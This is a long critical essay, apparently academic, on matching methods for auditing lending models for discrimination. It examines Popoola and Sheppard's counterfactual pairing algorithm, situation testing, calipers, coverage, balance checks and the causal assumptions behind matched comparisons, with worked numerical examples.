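Qureshi and colleagues first collect an applicant's nearest neighbours, then use the propensity score to weight the men among them. The weights correct for differences that remain between the groups, since even among close neighbours the women may, for example, work fewer hours than the men. A man with a propensity score of e gets a weight of e/(1 − e), so men whose records look more like the women's count for more. Suppose a neighbourhood contains four men and the lender refused one of them. The refused man has a score of 0.75 and a weight of 3, while the other three have scores of 0.5 and weights of 1. Weighting raises the men's rejection rate from 25% to 3/6, or 50%. If the lender also refused half of the women, the two groups' rates are then equal.

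(They also remove proxies before estimating the score, and give a correlation above 95% with group membership as an example. That is a very permissive cutoff. Postcode would pass it in most cities.)

Exact matching doesn't use distances. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (Pappadà and Pauli, 2022) uses a version that sorts each numerical feature into brackets and matches people who share a bracket on every feature. With brackets of $50,000 to $75,000 for income, 30% to 40% for debt-to-income and 75% to 90% for loan-to-value, the woman in the example has no counterpart. Ben comes closest, but his debt-to-income ratio is one percentage point outside the bracket.

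Brackets are easy to explain to a lender or a court, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with four brackets each make more than a million. Pappadà and Pauli deal with this by adding features one at a time. If a new feature leaves a person with no matches, she keeps the comparison from the previous step. The result depends on the order of the features, so they average it over 100 random orders. Everyone gets a score this way, though for someone with unusual finances it may be based on one or two features.

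Whichever distance the auditor picks, small errors in the records can change which applicant is the closest match. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, calculates how small the errors must be to guarantee that the match stays the same. If every record moves by at most ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε, because both may move. In the worst case, the current counterpart moves 2ε farther away and the runner-up moves 2ε closer, so the match is safe if the counterpart was closer by more than 4ε. Ben is closer than Carl by 0.13, so he is sure to remain the counterpart only if the errors stay below about 0.03 standard deviations, or some $670 of income. Larger errors won't necessarily change the match, but if they do, the audit could reach a different result even though the lender's model hasn't changed.

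### One counterpart or several

Popoola and Sheppard's algorithm never removes a counterpart from the pool, so one man can serve several women. Suppose two women earn $50,000 and $56,000, and the only men earn $54,000 and $64,000. With reuse, both women get the man on $54,000, and the two gaps add up to $6,000. Without reuse, the order matters:

- If the woman on $50,000 chooses first, she takes the man on $54,000 and the other woman gets the man on $64,000, for a total of $12,000.
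- If the woman on $56,000 chooses first, she takes the man on $54,000 and the total is $16,000.

Optimal matching chooses all the pairs together to minimize the total distance between matched applicants. According to *Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational Transplantation Studies*, it gives much the same results as nearest-neighbour matching in large populations.

Using the same applicant in several pairs makes the pairs closer but puts more weight on fewer people. *Assessing the short term impact of air pollution on mortality*, which matches days instead of people, allows reuse and describes the tradeoff as less bias for some loss of precision. Lending audits often have little choice but to reuse applicants. The New York sample has about twelve white applicants for every Black one, so matching every white applicant to a Black counterpart means using each Black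 applicant about twelve times on average. If a reused applicant has an unusual record, it appears in many pairs, and the auditor can't treat those pairs as independent evidence.

An auditor can also match each applicant with k counterparts instead of one and average their scores. The additional counterparts are less similar to the applicant, but the result depends less on any one person. If scores range from 0 to 1, replacing one of ten counterparts changes the average by at most 0.1, while replacing the only counterpart can change the result by as much as 1.

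Situation testing is the best-known method of this kind. The name originally referred to an experiment with people. As Qureshi and colleagues describe it, investigators send out two testers who are alike in everything relevant except, say, race. Both try to rent the same apartment or apply for the same job, and the investigators record what happens. In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed imitating this with existing records. (Later papers cite their article both as "Luong et al." and as "Thanh et al.".) The procedure for a woman who suspects discrimination is as follows:

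1. Find the k women whose records are nearest to hers. Alvarez and Ruggieri call them the control group.
2. Find the k men whose records are nearest to hers. They are the test group.
3. Calculate the share of each group that the lender refused, p_c for the women and p_t for the men.
4. Subtract to get Δp = p_c − p_t.

The method flags a potential case of discrimination if Δp exceeds a tolerated difference, usually zero. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini think the law or a regulator should set it, and mention the American four-fifths rule for hiring as a possible guide.

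The auditor needs the control group because the lender's refusal of the woman could be a fluke. By comparing k women with k men, the auditor learns whether the lender tends to treat women in her position worse than men in the same position.

The difference can still arise by chance, so Alvarez and Ruggieri add a one-sided confidence interval:

$$\text{lower end}=\Delta p-1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{k}+\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{k}}$$

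The interval has no upper limit, and the factor 1.645 corresponds to the usual confidence level of 95%. If the interval contains the tolerated difference, the case isn't statistically significant.

Suppose the lender refused 7 of the 10 nearest women and 4 of the 10 nearest men. Δp is 0.3, its standard error is 0.21, and the interval starts at −0.05, so the gap is not significant with k = 10. With the same rejection rates and k = 50, the interval starts at 0.14, and the gap is significant. But the fiftieth neighbour may be much less similar to the applicant than the tenth, so the larger k may make the estimate more precise at the expense of a close match.

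The formula is also unreliable for small groups. If the lender refused all of the 4 nearest women and none of the 4 nearest men, both terms under the square root are zero, and the interval shrinks to a point at Δp = 1, with no uncertainty despite a sample of only eight people. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small samples, and an auditor with k below 20 or so should probably use one. Testing every applicant also produces false positives. At a 95% confidence level, a perfectly fair lender with 6,744 Black applicants would still produce over 300 significant cases.

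Popoola and Sheppard's method resembles situation testing with k = 1 and no control group, so it has no comparable way to measure whether an individual applicant's result could be due to chance. The other big difference is its use of the label. Alvarez and Ruggieri state that they choose neighbours without using the protected attribute or the decision, and Qureshi and colleagues leave both out of their distance.

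### Matching on the label

Popoola and Sheppard match on the label so that both members of a pair have "identical ground-truth creditworthiness". Any difference in how the model reaches its decisions about them should then come from their group rather than from a real difference in risk. They took the idea of holding the label fixed from a paper they published two months earlier, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026). That paper compares each applicant with the average record of each group instead of with a matched person. Each average includes only people with the applicant's label, to fit a common fairness test called equalized odds. A model passes that test if, among people with the same true outcome, it approves both groups at the same rate.

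Matching on the label has some merit. If the label is repayment, it can contain information that F lacks. Two applicants may have the same income and debts, but if one later repaid and the other defaulted, they probably differed in some way from the start. In the synthetic data, where the label depends only on the financial features and random noise, matching on the label does no harm.

Even a repayment label is only a rough guide to creditworthiness. A borrower with a 95% chance of repaying and one with a 60% chance may both repay, and the algorithm would treat them as equally creditworthy.

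The bigger difficulty is that nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 620 from white applicants and 680 from Black applicants. The repayment data then contain no Black borrowers with scores between 620 and 680, the people the lender wronged. The remaining Black borrowers score at least 680, and their nearest white counterparts will mostly score about the same, so an auditor could match every one of them closely and still miss the double standard. Popoola and Sheppard call selective labelling a limitation of all financial modelling. That's fair, but a method that doesn't match on the label is less affected, because it can keep refused applicants in the pool and compare the scores the model gives them.

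The problem is worse with HMDA data, which don't cover repayment. Popoola and Sheppard don't say what label they use for these data, but it can hardly be repayment. They give loan approval as a general example of a positive label. If the label is the lender's decision, the algorithm pairs a refused Black applicant with a refused white one, and the pairs reflect any past discrimination in those decisions.

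In the example of the two-sided city, the lender refuses all northerners, who include 80 of the 100 Black applicants and 20 of the 100 white ones. A model trained on those decisions learns to refuse northerners too, and matching on finances alone reveals the 60-point gap. If applicants must also match on the label, the 80 refused Black applicants share the 20 refused white applicants as counterparts. All of them are northerners, so the model refuses both members of every such pair. The 20 approved Black applicants are matched with approved white applicants from the south side, and the model approves both. The measured gap therefore falls from 60 points to zero.

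Any model that reproduces the lender's past decisions perfectly will give the same decision to both members of every pair, however the lender made those decisions. Popoola and Sheppard's ordinary neural network for the HMDA data, trained without any fairness constraint, came close to that, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.989.

The comparison is mainly of the model's explanations, which can differ even when both labels and both decisions agree, so it can still be informative after matching on the label. But matching on the label can produce misleading pairs. A lender might refuse a Black applicant with good finances out of prejudice. His counterpart is the refused white applicant with the most similar finances on record. If the lender had no prejudice against white applicants, it presumably refused this one for some other reason, such as a terrible credit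 score, which the public HMDA files don't show. The two look identical in their recorded finances and have the same label, but only the Black applicant is a good credit risk. Here matching on the label makes the pair less alike in creditworthiness than matching on finances alone would have.

The rule also excludes the overlap approvals that bank examiners look for in loan files. If the lender had approved a man with exactly the same finances as the woman in the worked example, his approval would be strong evidence for her case, but the algorithm would match her with Ben instead.

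An auditor can check how much matching on the label matters by deleting the condition y_i = y from the formula and rematching everyone. If a new gap appears, matching on the label was masking it. The gap could be discrimination or a real difference in risk, but the auditor can at least see it. With HMDA data, I think the version without the label should be the default.

### Where the idea comes from

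Popoola and Sheppard write that pairing people in this way follows "standard practice in counterfactual fairness auditing" when no causal model is available. Their only citation for this is *Perfect Match*, a paper by Schwab and colleagues about training neural networks to predict how a treatment would affect an individual, such as how visits from a specialist would affect a child's cognitive development. The paper isn't about fairness or auditing.

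Treatment effects are hard to estimate because each person receives only one treatment, and the people who receive a given treatment differ from those who don't. Schwab and colleagues train a neural network on small batches of records. For each record in a batch, they add the nearest record from every other treatment, as measured by propensity score, so that the batch looks more like data from a randomised experiment. They use the matches to help train the network and don't present them as other versions of particular people, and there is no protected attribute.

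One part of the paper comes close to what Popoola and Sheppard do. To choose between trained networks, Schwab and colleagues need each person's outcome under the treatment that person didn't receive. They use the outcome of the nearest person who did receive it, measured by Euclidean distance on the features. The citation therefore supports the general idea of using a neighbour's outcome in place of an unobserved one, but it doesn't show that fairness auditors commonly do this.

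Schwab and colleagues also state assumptions that are hard to carry over to lending. For example, they match on features people had before the treatment, and they assume that, given those features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the outcomes. But an applicant's income and debts come after her sex or race and may partly result from it.

Popoola and Sheppard had better precedents available. Statisticians have long used matching to compare treated and untreated people outside experiments. *So Many Choices* suggests that matching may be the earliest alternative to regression, and says it became more practical once researchers had distance measures that combine many features. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini applied matching to discrimination in 2011 by comparing decisions about real applicants. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists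 their work among methods for discovering discrimination, and describes a "twin test" in which two people who are identical except for sex should get the same prediction. She considers passing this test necessary but not sufficient, because a bank that refuses everyone from certain neighbourhoods still treats twins from the same neighbourhood alike.

Researchers have since tried other ways of choosing the neighbours. Qureshi and colleagues used propensity scores, and Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, used a causal graph to help find similar people. The causal graph requires some of the causal knowledge that matching was supposed to make unnecessary.

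## Distance thresholds and rejected matches

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a match if there is anyone to search, however distant that match is. In the worked example, the search pairs Ben with a refused woman who earns $60,000, at a match distance of 0.87. If the only man the lender had refused earned $160,000, the search would return him instead. He would be five standard deviations from her on income alone, so a gap between their scores would be very weak evidence of how the model treats women.

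Auditors can prevent this by setting a distance threshold δ. An applicant whose counterpart is farther away than δ stays unmatched and drops out of the audit. With δ = 0.9 the woman keeps Ben as her counterpart, and with δ = 0.5 she has none. Coverage is the share of applicants who keep a counterpart.

Popoola and Sheppard's algorithm rejects a match only if δ is above zero and the match distance exceeds δ. Setting δ to zero therefore turns the rule off, and everyone keeps their nearest neighbour, however distant. This is a common programming convention, but it's confusing because a threshold just above zero would reject almost every match.

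The paper doesn't report which distance threshold it used. It says match quality is monitored through "the coverage and distance metrics reported by Algorithm 1", but the algorithm as printed outputs only the counterparts, and the paper gives no coverage or match distances for any of its four datasets. Its formula for a model's overall score divides by the total number of people instead of the number matched, which suggests that nobody was rejected. The paper also argues that any remaining difference for a perfectly fair model is "bounded by match quality", but without the distances, a reader can't tell whether that bound is tight or too loose to be useful.

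### Calipers in statistics

Statisticians call thresholds like δ calipers and have used them for decades. Exact matches can be rare, so researchers have to decide how much difference to allow within a pair. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) describes a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 treated people and 523 untreated ones and found only 23 pairs who matched exactly on six characteristics.

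Cochran and Rubin worked out an answer in 1973 for the case of a single continuous variable. Suppose that Black and white applicants differ in income and that this alone produces a 10-point gap in approval rates. Matching on income removes most of the gap, and a tighter caliper removes more:

| Largest income difference allowed, in standard deviations | Share of the bias removed | What is left of a 10-point gap |
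|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.1 points |
| 0.4 | 95% | 0.5 points |
| 0.6 | 89% | 1.1 points |
| 0.8 | 82% | 1.8 points |
| 1.0 | 74% | 2.6 points |

*Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means* (Austin, 2010) quotes the percentages from their work. The percentages are based on the assumptions that the variable is equally spread out in both groups and that the outcome depends on it linearly.

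Rosenbaum and Rubin (1985), in *Constructing a Control Group Using Multivariate Matched Sampling Methods*, extended the idea to many variables. They were planning a study of 221 Danish children whose mothers had taken barbiturates during pregnancy, and needed a comparison group from 7,027 other children. With 20 background variables, even two categories per variable would give more than a million combinations. When they tried matching by category, 95 of the 221 exposed children had no partner. They kept those 95 in the study because these children differed systematically from the ones with partners.

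Instead they compared three methods that matched everyone. The first used only the propensity score, which here is the probability that a child with a given background was exposed. The second used Mahalanobis distance on all the variables, including the propensity score. The third narrowed the pool to children with a similar propensity score and then chose the nearest by Mahalanobis distance. Before matching, the two groups' average propensity scores (on a log-odds scale) were 77% of a standard deviation apart. The second method left a difference of 20%, while the other two left 3%.

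The caliper in this much-cited paper helped to choose among candidates and did not exclude any exposed child. Using a caliper to reject people altogether is a different practice, and Rosenbaum and Rubin took care to avoid the losses it causes.

According to Stuart, they generally suggested a caliper of 0.25 standard deviations. Most people now use 0.2, which Austin tested in simulations. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 patients with ten background variables, and about a quarter of the patients received a treatment whose effect was known. Austin tried 50 calipers, from 0.05 to 2.5 standard deviations. When at least some of the variables were continuous, a caliper of about 0.2 gave the smallest average squared error and removed at least 98% of the bias. The width hardly mattered when all ten were yes-or-no variables. It also made little difference in a real sample of 7,613 heart-failure patients,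 where tightening the caliper from about 1 to 0.05 lost only 24 of 2,078 pairs.

The 0.2 caliper is still the default. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* teaches it to beginners. *Causal inference via propensity scores for case-control studies* (2026) calls it the standard recommendation, but finds it too permissive for its own design and tries a series of tighter calipers.

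An auditor who matches on F can't simply use Austin's caliper, though. It applied to the log-odds of the propensity score, a single number computed from ten patient variables. Two applicants can be close on that number and still have different finances. To learn how the model treats a particular woman, the auditor needs a counterpart who is close to her on every feature, which is much harder to find than one who is close on a single score.

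### Why the number of features matters

A short calculation shows how much harder. Suppose there are N candidates in the other group and k features in F. Write p(x) for the density of candidates around the applicant, meaning the share of them per unit of volume. A ball of radius r around the applicant has volume V·rᵏ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions, so it should contain about N·p(x)·V·rᵏ candidates. The nearest candidate lies roughly where this number reaches 1:

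$$r\approx\left(\frac{1}{N\,p(x)\,V}\right)^{1/k}$$

The chance that at least one candidate lies within δ is then about 1 − exp(−(δ/r)ᵏ).

Take 2,000 candidates whose standardised features are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), and an applicant who is one standard deviation from the average on every feature. That is a typical applicant, in the sense that her squared distance from the average person equals the mean for the whole population. The density at her position is (2πe)^(−k/2). The results below come from these formulas and not from any published audit:

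| Features in F | Distance to the nearest candidate | Chance of a match if δ = 0.2 | If δ = 0.5 | If δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 3% | 87% |
| 10 | 1.8 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.4% |

With two features the nearest candidate is practically a twin. With ten, the distance of 1.8 is what results if the two people differ by more than half a standard deviation on every single feature. Two people picked at random would be about 4.5 apart, so searching through 2,000 candidates brings the distance down by only 60%. A threshold of 1 would reject nearly everyone. (Applicants with more average finances have more candidates around them, but even counting them, fewer than 2% of all applicants would keep a counterpart.)

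Collecting more data brings matches closer, but only slowly when there are many features. With k features, halving the distance takes 2ᵏ times as many candidates, which is 4 times as many for two features and 1,024 times as many for ten. The auditor with 2,000 candidates would need about two million to halve the distance on ten features.

The case with ten features is close to one that Popoola and Sheppard tested, using synthetic data with 10,000 records and ten financial features. They trained on four fifths of the records at a time, so if the groups and labels are about equal in size, each of the four parts the algorithm searches holds around 2,000 people. The synthetic dataset was the only one where nobody could dispute the choice of F, and it may well have the worst matches. For German Credit, with seven features and an average of 200 training records in each part, the same formula gives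 a distance of about 1.6.

Real financial records don't follow this pattern exactly. Several of the German Credit features take only a few values, which makes close matches easier to find. In HMDA data, the loan amount, property value and loan-to-value ratio move together, so six features carry less information than six independent ones would. But incomes are skewed, so high-income applicants are farther from their nearest neighbours than they would be under a bell curve. The general pattern should still hold, and it agrees with Stuart's report that, in practice, Mahalanobis distance works quite well with fewer than eight variables and less well with many.

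It also means that no fixed δ suits every audit. For distances that combine many features, *Matching with Text Data* (2018) gives a rule of thumb of setting the caliper to 0.25 or 0.5 times the standard deviation of the distances between all possible pairs of a treated and an untreated person. In the bell-curve example, this standard deviation is between 0.9 and 1 for every feature count in the table, so the rule would always set δ at about 0.25 or 0.5. It would keep everyone when there are two features and no one when there are ten.

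### Brackets in the mortgage data

Auditors who match by brackets don't need a distance, and they can keep nearly everyone. Ghoba and Colaner (2021), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, used HMDA records of home-purchase applications from 2019, with 362,652 applications from Black applicants and 2,824,322 from non-Hispanic white applicants. For each Black application they looked for a white one that was the same on every variable except race and the outcomes. The variables included sex, state and type of loan, and they sorted three financial ones into brackets with these boundaries:

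| Feature | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| Income, in thousands of dollars | 32, 53, 107, 374 |
| Debt-to-income ratio, % | 0, 20, 30, 36, 40, 45, 50, 60 |
| Loan-to-value ratio, % | 40, 60, 79, 81, 90, 100 |

They found counterparts for 339,849 of the Black applications, or 93.7%. The large pool of white applicants helped, and so did the wide income brackets. One runs from $53,000 to $107,000, so an applicant near the bottom can have a counterpart who earns twice as much. The next runs from $107,000 to $374,000, so an applicant on $106,000 can't have a counterpart on $108,000. The other two features have much narrower brackets around the values that lenders are likely to use as cutoffs. The bracket from 79% to 81% seems designed to isolate loans of 80% of the property's value, above which lenders usually want mortgage insurance.

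Wide income brackets can produce an approval gap on their own. Suppose the Black applicants in the bracket from $53,000 to $107,000 earn $72,000 on average and the white applicants matched with them earn $80,000. A model that ignores race and adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability of approval for each extra $1,000 of income would show an average gap of 1.6 percentage points within these pairs, all of it due to income.

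Missing values are another weak point. Ghoba and Colaner matched applications that were missing similar information, then filled the gaps with the average. Two applicants with no recorded income could therefore form a pair and receive the same income, even if their real incomes differed.

A caliper centred on the applicant avoids the arbitrary edges of a bracket. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (Che, Meng and Miratrix, 2024) extends bracket matching to use such calipers. They can limit the overall distance or the difference in each feature, and their width can vary by applicant. A limit for each feature, such as "income within $5,000 and debt-to-income ratio within two points", is as easy to explain to a lender as a bracket.

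### Who loses a counterpart

Applicants whose matches are rejected mostly have unusual finances, or at least finances that are unusual in the other group, so they are not a random sample. In the example with six features and 2,000 candidates, an applicant who is average in every respect is about 0.5 from her nearest candidate. For an applicant so unusual that only 6% of people are farther from the average, the distance is about 1.3. A threshold of 1 will usually keep the first applicant and drop the second.

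The audit's conclusion covers only people in the overlap, or common support, which is the region where both groups have members. Suppose a lender has 1,000 Black applicants, 200 of whom earn less than $30,000, and no white applicant earns that little. The auditor matches the other 800, finds no gap in any pair, and reports that the model treats Black and white applicants alike. That conclusion doesn't cover the 200 unmatched applicants. The model might be refusing all of them for a bad reason, and the auditor can't check by matching because there are no comparable white applicants.

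Dropping the threshold to keep the 200 applicants wouldn't help, because it would pair them with white applicants who earn far more. Rosenbaum and Rubin had a similar problem with three of the exposed Danish children, whose log-odds scores were −1.2, −1.3 and −3.9, while the lowest score among the 7,027 unexposed children was −0.6. They matched all three anyway, though the child at −3.9 can't have had a close match.

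Statisticians disagree somewhat on whether it is worse to accept inexact matches or to drop people who have no close match. Stuart cites evidence that requiring exact matches can bias a result more than accepting inexact ones, because it excludes so many people. That argument is about estimating an average for the whole group. For an audit that makes claims about individuals, I'd rather have fewer, closer pairs, as long as the auditor discloses who is missing.

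Group size affects coverage too, even if two groups have identical finances. In the New York mortgage sample, each Black applicant has 82,721 white candidates, while each white applicant has only 6,744 Black candidates. Applying the formula with six features, and assuming for simplicity that both groups have the same bell-curve distribution, a typical applicant's chance of keeping a counterpart is as follows:

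| δ | Black applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 28% |
| 0.8 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 1.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With δ = 0.6, overall coverage would be about 33%, because most applicants are white. Reporting only that figure would greatly understate coverage for Black applicants, the people the audit is supposed to protect. In a sample where the protected group is the larger one, reporting only overall coverage could hide how few of its members have a counterpart.

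Ghoba and Colaner's 93.7% covers only Black applications, which is the right figure for their question, but they don't describe the 22,803 applications they lost. Some of those applicants may have had ordinary finances but a rare combination of state, loan type and missing information. Stuart suggests defining the discarded group by one or two variables where possible. A regulator can use the statement "the audit covers Black applicants who earn more than $30,000", but not "the audit covers applicants with a match distance below 0.6".

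### Choosing a threshold

The auditor should fix δ before looking at the model's scores. Stuart argues that in matching generally, researchers who don't look at outcomes while matching can't pick, or appear to pick, the sample that gives the answer they want. In a fairness audit, a lender would be tempted to choose the threshold that produces the smallest gap, and a plaintiff the one that produces the largest.

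One way to choose δ is to ask what differences a loan officer would ignore. Suppose the answer is $5,000 of income, two points of debt-to-income ratio and two points of loan-to-value ratio. In the worked example, these are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations, so a counterpart at all three limits is at a distance of √(0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.38. However, δ = 0.38 would also admit someone who differs only in income, by $7,500. An auditor who wants to enforce the $5,000 limit has to set a separate limit for each feature.

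An auditor can also choose the threshold by starting from the model's score. Che and colleagues show that a caliper limits the bias that inexact matching can cause. For example, if moving one standard deviation in any direction on F changes the score by at most 0.04, then the scores of two people within δ = 0.5 of each other can differ by at most 0.02 because of their finances. An auditor who cares about gaps of 0.05 could accept that. The auditor can estimate the 0.04 by running slightly altered records through the model. The true figure may be much larger near a cutoff, where a neural network's score can change abruptly, and the limit doesn't cover features outside F.

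The threshold can also be calculated from the data. *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2023) considers a caliper equal to the largest distance between any person and their nearest neighbour in the other group, which gives everyone at least one match. But a single unusual applicant can then determine the threshold for the entire audit, so this number is more useful as a measure of how far apart the worst pair is than as a choice of δ.

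### What to report

Whatever the threshold, a reader needs a few facts to judge the pairs:

- δ itself, the features in F and how the auditor scaled them.
- Coverage for each group, and a description of the people without a counterpart.
- The distribution of match distances. A median and a 90th percentile are much better than an average, which can hide a few terrible pairs.
- The balance of each feature, meaning how similar the two matched groups are on it.
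- How well a classifier can guess the group from the matched features.
- The result at several thresholds.

The usual measure of balance is the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by a standard deviation. If matched women earn $1,000 less than their counterparts on average and the standard deviation is $20,000, the difference is 0.05. Stuart recommends a difference of at most 0.25, and a ratio of the groups' variances between 0.5 and 2, before researchers adjust the results by regression. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) uses a stricter limit of 0.10, which is also common. Significance tests are unsuitable for checking balance because they are less likely to detect an imbalance in a smaller sample. Stuart describes an example in which discarding people at random appeared to improve the balance.

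Good balance doesn't guarantee good pairs. If a woman on $40,000 is matched with a man on $60,000, and a woman on $60,000 with a man on $40,000, the average incomes are identical and the standardised difference is zero, but neither pair is useful because the incomes differ by $20,000. Good balance doesn't guarantee reliable estimates of averages either. In the simulations in *Propensity Score Propagation*, the average standardised difference stayed below 0.035 for each of five variables, but the confidence intervals still missed the true effect more often than they should have.

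Checking one feature at a time can also miss a difference in combinations, such as high income together with high debt. Ghoba and Colaner used a check that can catch this. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to guess an applicant's race from the seven other features in the matched data. It reached an AUC of 55% on the held-back quarter of the pairs. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random Black applicant as more likely to be Black than a random white applicant, so 50% is no better than guessing.

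They call this result nearly random and conclude that the matched data contains no significant proxy for race. That conclusion is a bit generous, because the test set held some 85,000 pairs, and chance alone would rarely push the AUC above 50.3% in a set that large. Since both members of a pair fall into the same brackets, the forest was presumably detecting differences within the brackets, such as white applicants earning more within the range from $53,000 to $107,000. If the combination of features that best separates the groups is normally distributed in each group, an AUC of 55% corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.18, which is within the limit of 0.25 but above the stricter limit of 0.10. They don't give the AUC before matching, so it is also unclear how much matching improved the balance between the groups.

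*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), for example, reports results at more than one threshold when comparing the later citations of submissions with similar review scores. Requiring identical average scores gave 1,012 pairs and a difference of 0.17 percentile points. Allowing the averages to differ by up to 0.25 points gave 1,773 pairs and a difference of 1.93 percentile points, with a standardised difference of 0.18 in the review scores. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. The paper notes that the second estimate describes a different sample, so the change from 0.17 to 1.93 could come from worse matches, different submissions or chance.

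Checking how the threshold δ affects the results is easier if the same person can serve in several pairs. Each applicant's nearest neighbour is then the same whatever δ is, so tightening the threshold removes pairs without changing the remaining ones. The auditor can run the matching once, sort the pairs by distance and plot the gap in scores against distance. If the gap is about the same at every distance, the choice of δ hardly matters. If the gap appears only among distant pairs, the obvious explanation is poor matching, but the model may also treat people with unusual finances differently depending on their group. The plot can't separate these two explanations, because the applicants with unusual finances are the ones who lack close counterparts.

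## What a matched counterpart estimates, and what it leaves out

Suppose an auditor pairs most of the women who applied to a lender with closely matched men, and the women still score lower. This gap alone does not show that being a woman lowered their scores. Popoola and Sheppard disclaim causal validity for their pairs, but in the next sentence they say that matched people "approximate demographic interventions". That is still a causal claim, because it implies that the pairs roughly show the effect of changing a person's demographic group.

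To state the claim exactly, write S(a, f) for the score that a person would receive with attribute a and finances f, whatever their real attribute and finances are. Among people with finances f, an auditor who pairs women (A = 1) with men (A = 0) observes

$$E[S\mid A=1,F=f]-E[S\mid A=0,F=f]$$

and wants to read it as

$$E[S(1,f)-S(0,f)\mid F=f]$$

which is the average change in score from changing sex alone. Reading the gap as the whole effect of sex takes four premises:

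1. Once F is fixed, the groups do not differ in any unmeasured factor that affects the score.
2. People with similar finances exist in both groups.
3. A near match behaves like an exact one.
4. The protected attribute does not itself change F.

### Factors outside the financial feature set

A loan officer may have read an applicant's pay slips, bank statements and full credit report, none of which HMDA records contain. If Black and white applicants with the same recorded finances differ in what these documents show, the matched comparison has omitted-variable bias, and no check on the recorded fields can show how large it is.

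Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, simulate what happens when an analyst lacks one item that the decision-makers used. In the simulation, prosecutors consider each arrested person's race, criminal record and arrest report when deciding whether to charge them. The prosecutors are more likely to charge a Black person by a known amount, between 20 and 40 percentage points. The police are biased too, both in whom they arrest and in what they write in their reports. An analyst who has all three items estimates the prosecutors' bias correctly however biased the arrests are, and 94% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. Without the arrest report, the estimates are too low, and only 1% to 30% of the intervals contain the true value.

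This is encouraging for lending in one respect. The analyst needed to know only what information the prosecutors had, not why the police arrested anyone. An auditor likewise needs only the facts the lender used, which are far fewer than all the facts that shaped an applicant's life. The lender can list those facts for a scoring model, but nobody can be sure what a loan officer considered.

But F usually omits part of that list, because the auditor deliberately excludes proxies such as postcode. "With finances held fixed" therefore means only that the effect doesn't pass through F, though it can still pass through anything F leaves out.

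### Comparable people and close pairs

An auditor can see a lack of overlap between the groups in the data, unlike hidden factors, because some applicants have no close counterpart. However, the auditor can't fully satisfy both the overlap premise and the premise about hidden factors, because each feature added to F removes a possible hidden difference but makes close matches rarer.

Near matches are risky in lending because lenders use cutoffs. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 45%. A woman at 45.2% and a man at 44.8% are only 0.04 standard deviations apart if the standard deviation is 10 points, but the lender refuses her and approves him. Over many pairs, these errors cancel out if they are equally common in both directions, but not if women have slightly higher debt-to-income ratios than their counterparts. In both cases, an individual applicant's result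 can be wrong.

### Finances that depend on group membership

Wage discrimination, segregation and inherited wealth all affect the finances an applicant can report on the form, so the premise that group membership leaves finances unchanged would have few defenders.

In the earlier equation, being a woman lowers income by 10. Suppose the lender's score is income minus 3 points for women. A woman who earns 45 scores 42 and a man who earns 45 scores 45, so matching finds a gap of 3. Her structural counterfactual earns 55 and scores 55, which is a gap of 13. Of those 13 points, 3 are the direct effect of her sex, which remains when her finances are held fixed, and 10 are the indirect effect, which passes through her finances. Under counterfactual fairness, all 13 points count against the lender, but matching can at best find the 3 points of direct effect.

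The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on which income is held fixed. If the lender deducts the 3 points only from women who earn less than 50, the direct effect is 3 points with her income held at 45. With her income held at 55, which she would have earned as a man, the direct effect is zero and all 13 points are indirect. An auditor who reports a direct effect has to say which finances they held fixed. Matching her with a man who earns 45 holds her actual finances fixed.

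Loftus and colleagues discuss a famous case in which the direct effect is close to zero but people still disagree about whether the result was fair. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of male and 34.6% of female graduate applicants. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective departments, so comparing applicants within departments removes the gap. The researchers who analysed the data still concluded that socialisation and education had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Whether this counts against the university depends on whether it is accountable for that steering. The same dispute arises over a lender that relies on income.

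So far, matching has answered a narrow question correctly, but it can get even that question wrong if a hidden factor affects both finances and the decision. Suppose there are 120 white and 120 Black applicants, and half of each group have unstable jobs. The lender phones employers, refuses everyone with an unstable job and considers nothing else, so race has no effect on any decision. The auditor's data include debts but not job stability.

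| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable job, high debt, refused | 60 | 60 |
| Stable job, high debt, approved | 0 | 30 |
| Stable job, low debt, approved | 60 | 30 |

Some Black applicants with stable jobs have high debts because their families had less wealth to help them. Among people with high debts, the lender refuses all the white applicants but only 67% of the Black ones. An auditor who matches on debt would conclude that the lender favours Black applicants. For the same reason, matching on debt could make a lender that discriminates against Black applicants look even-handed.

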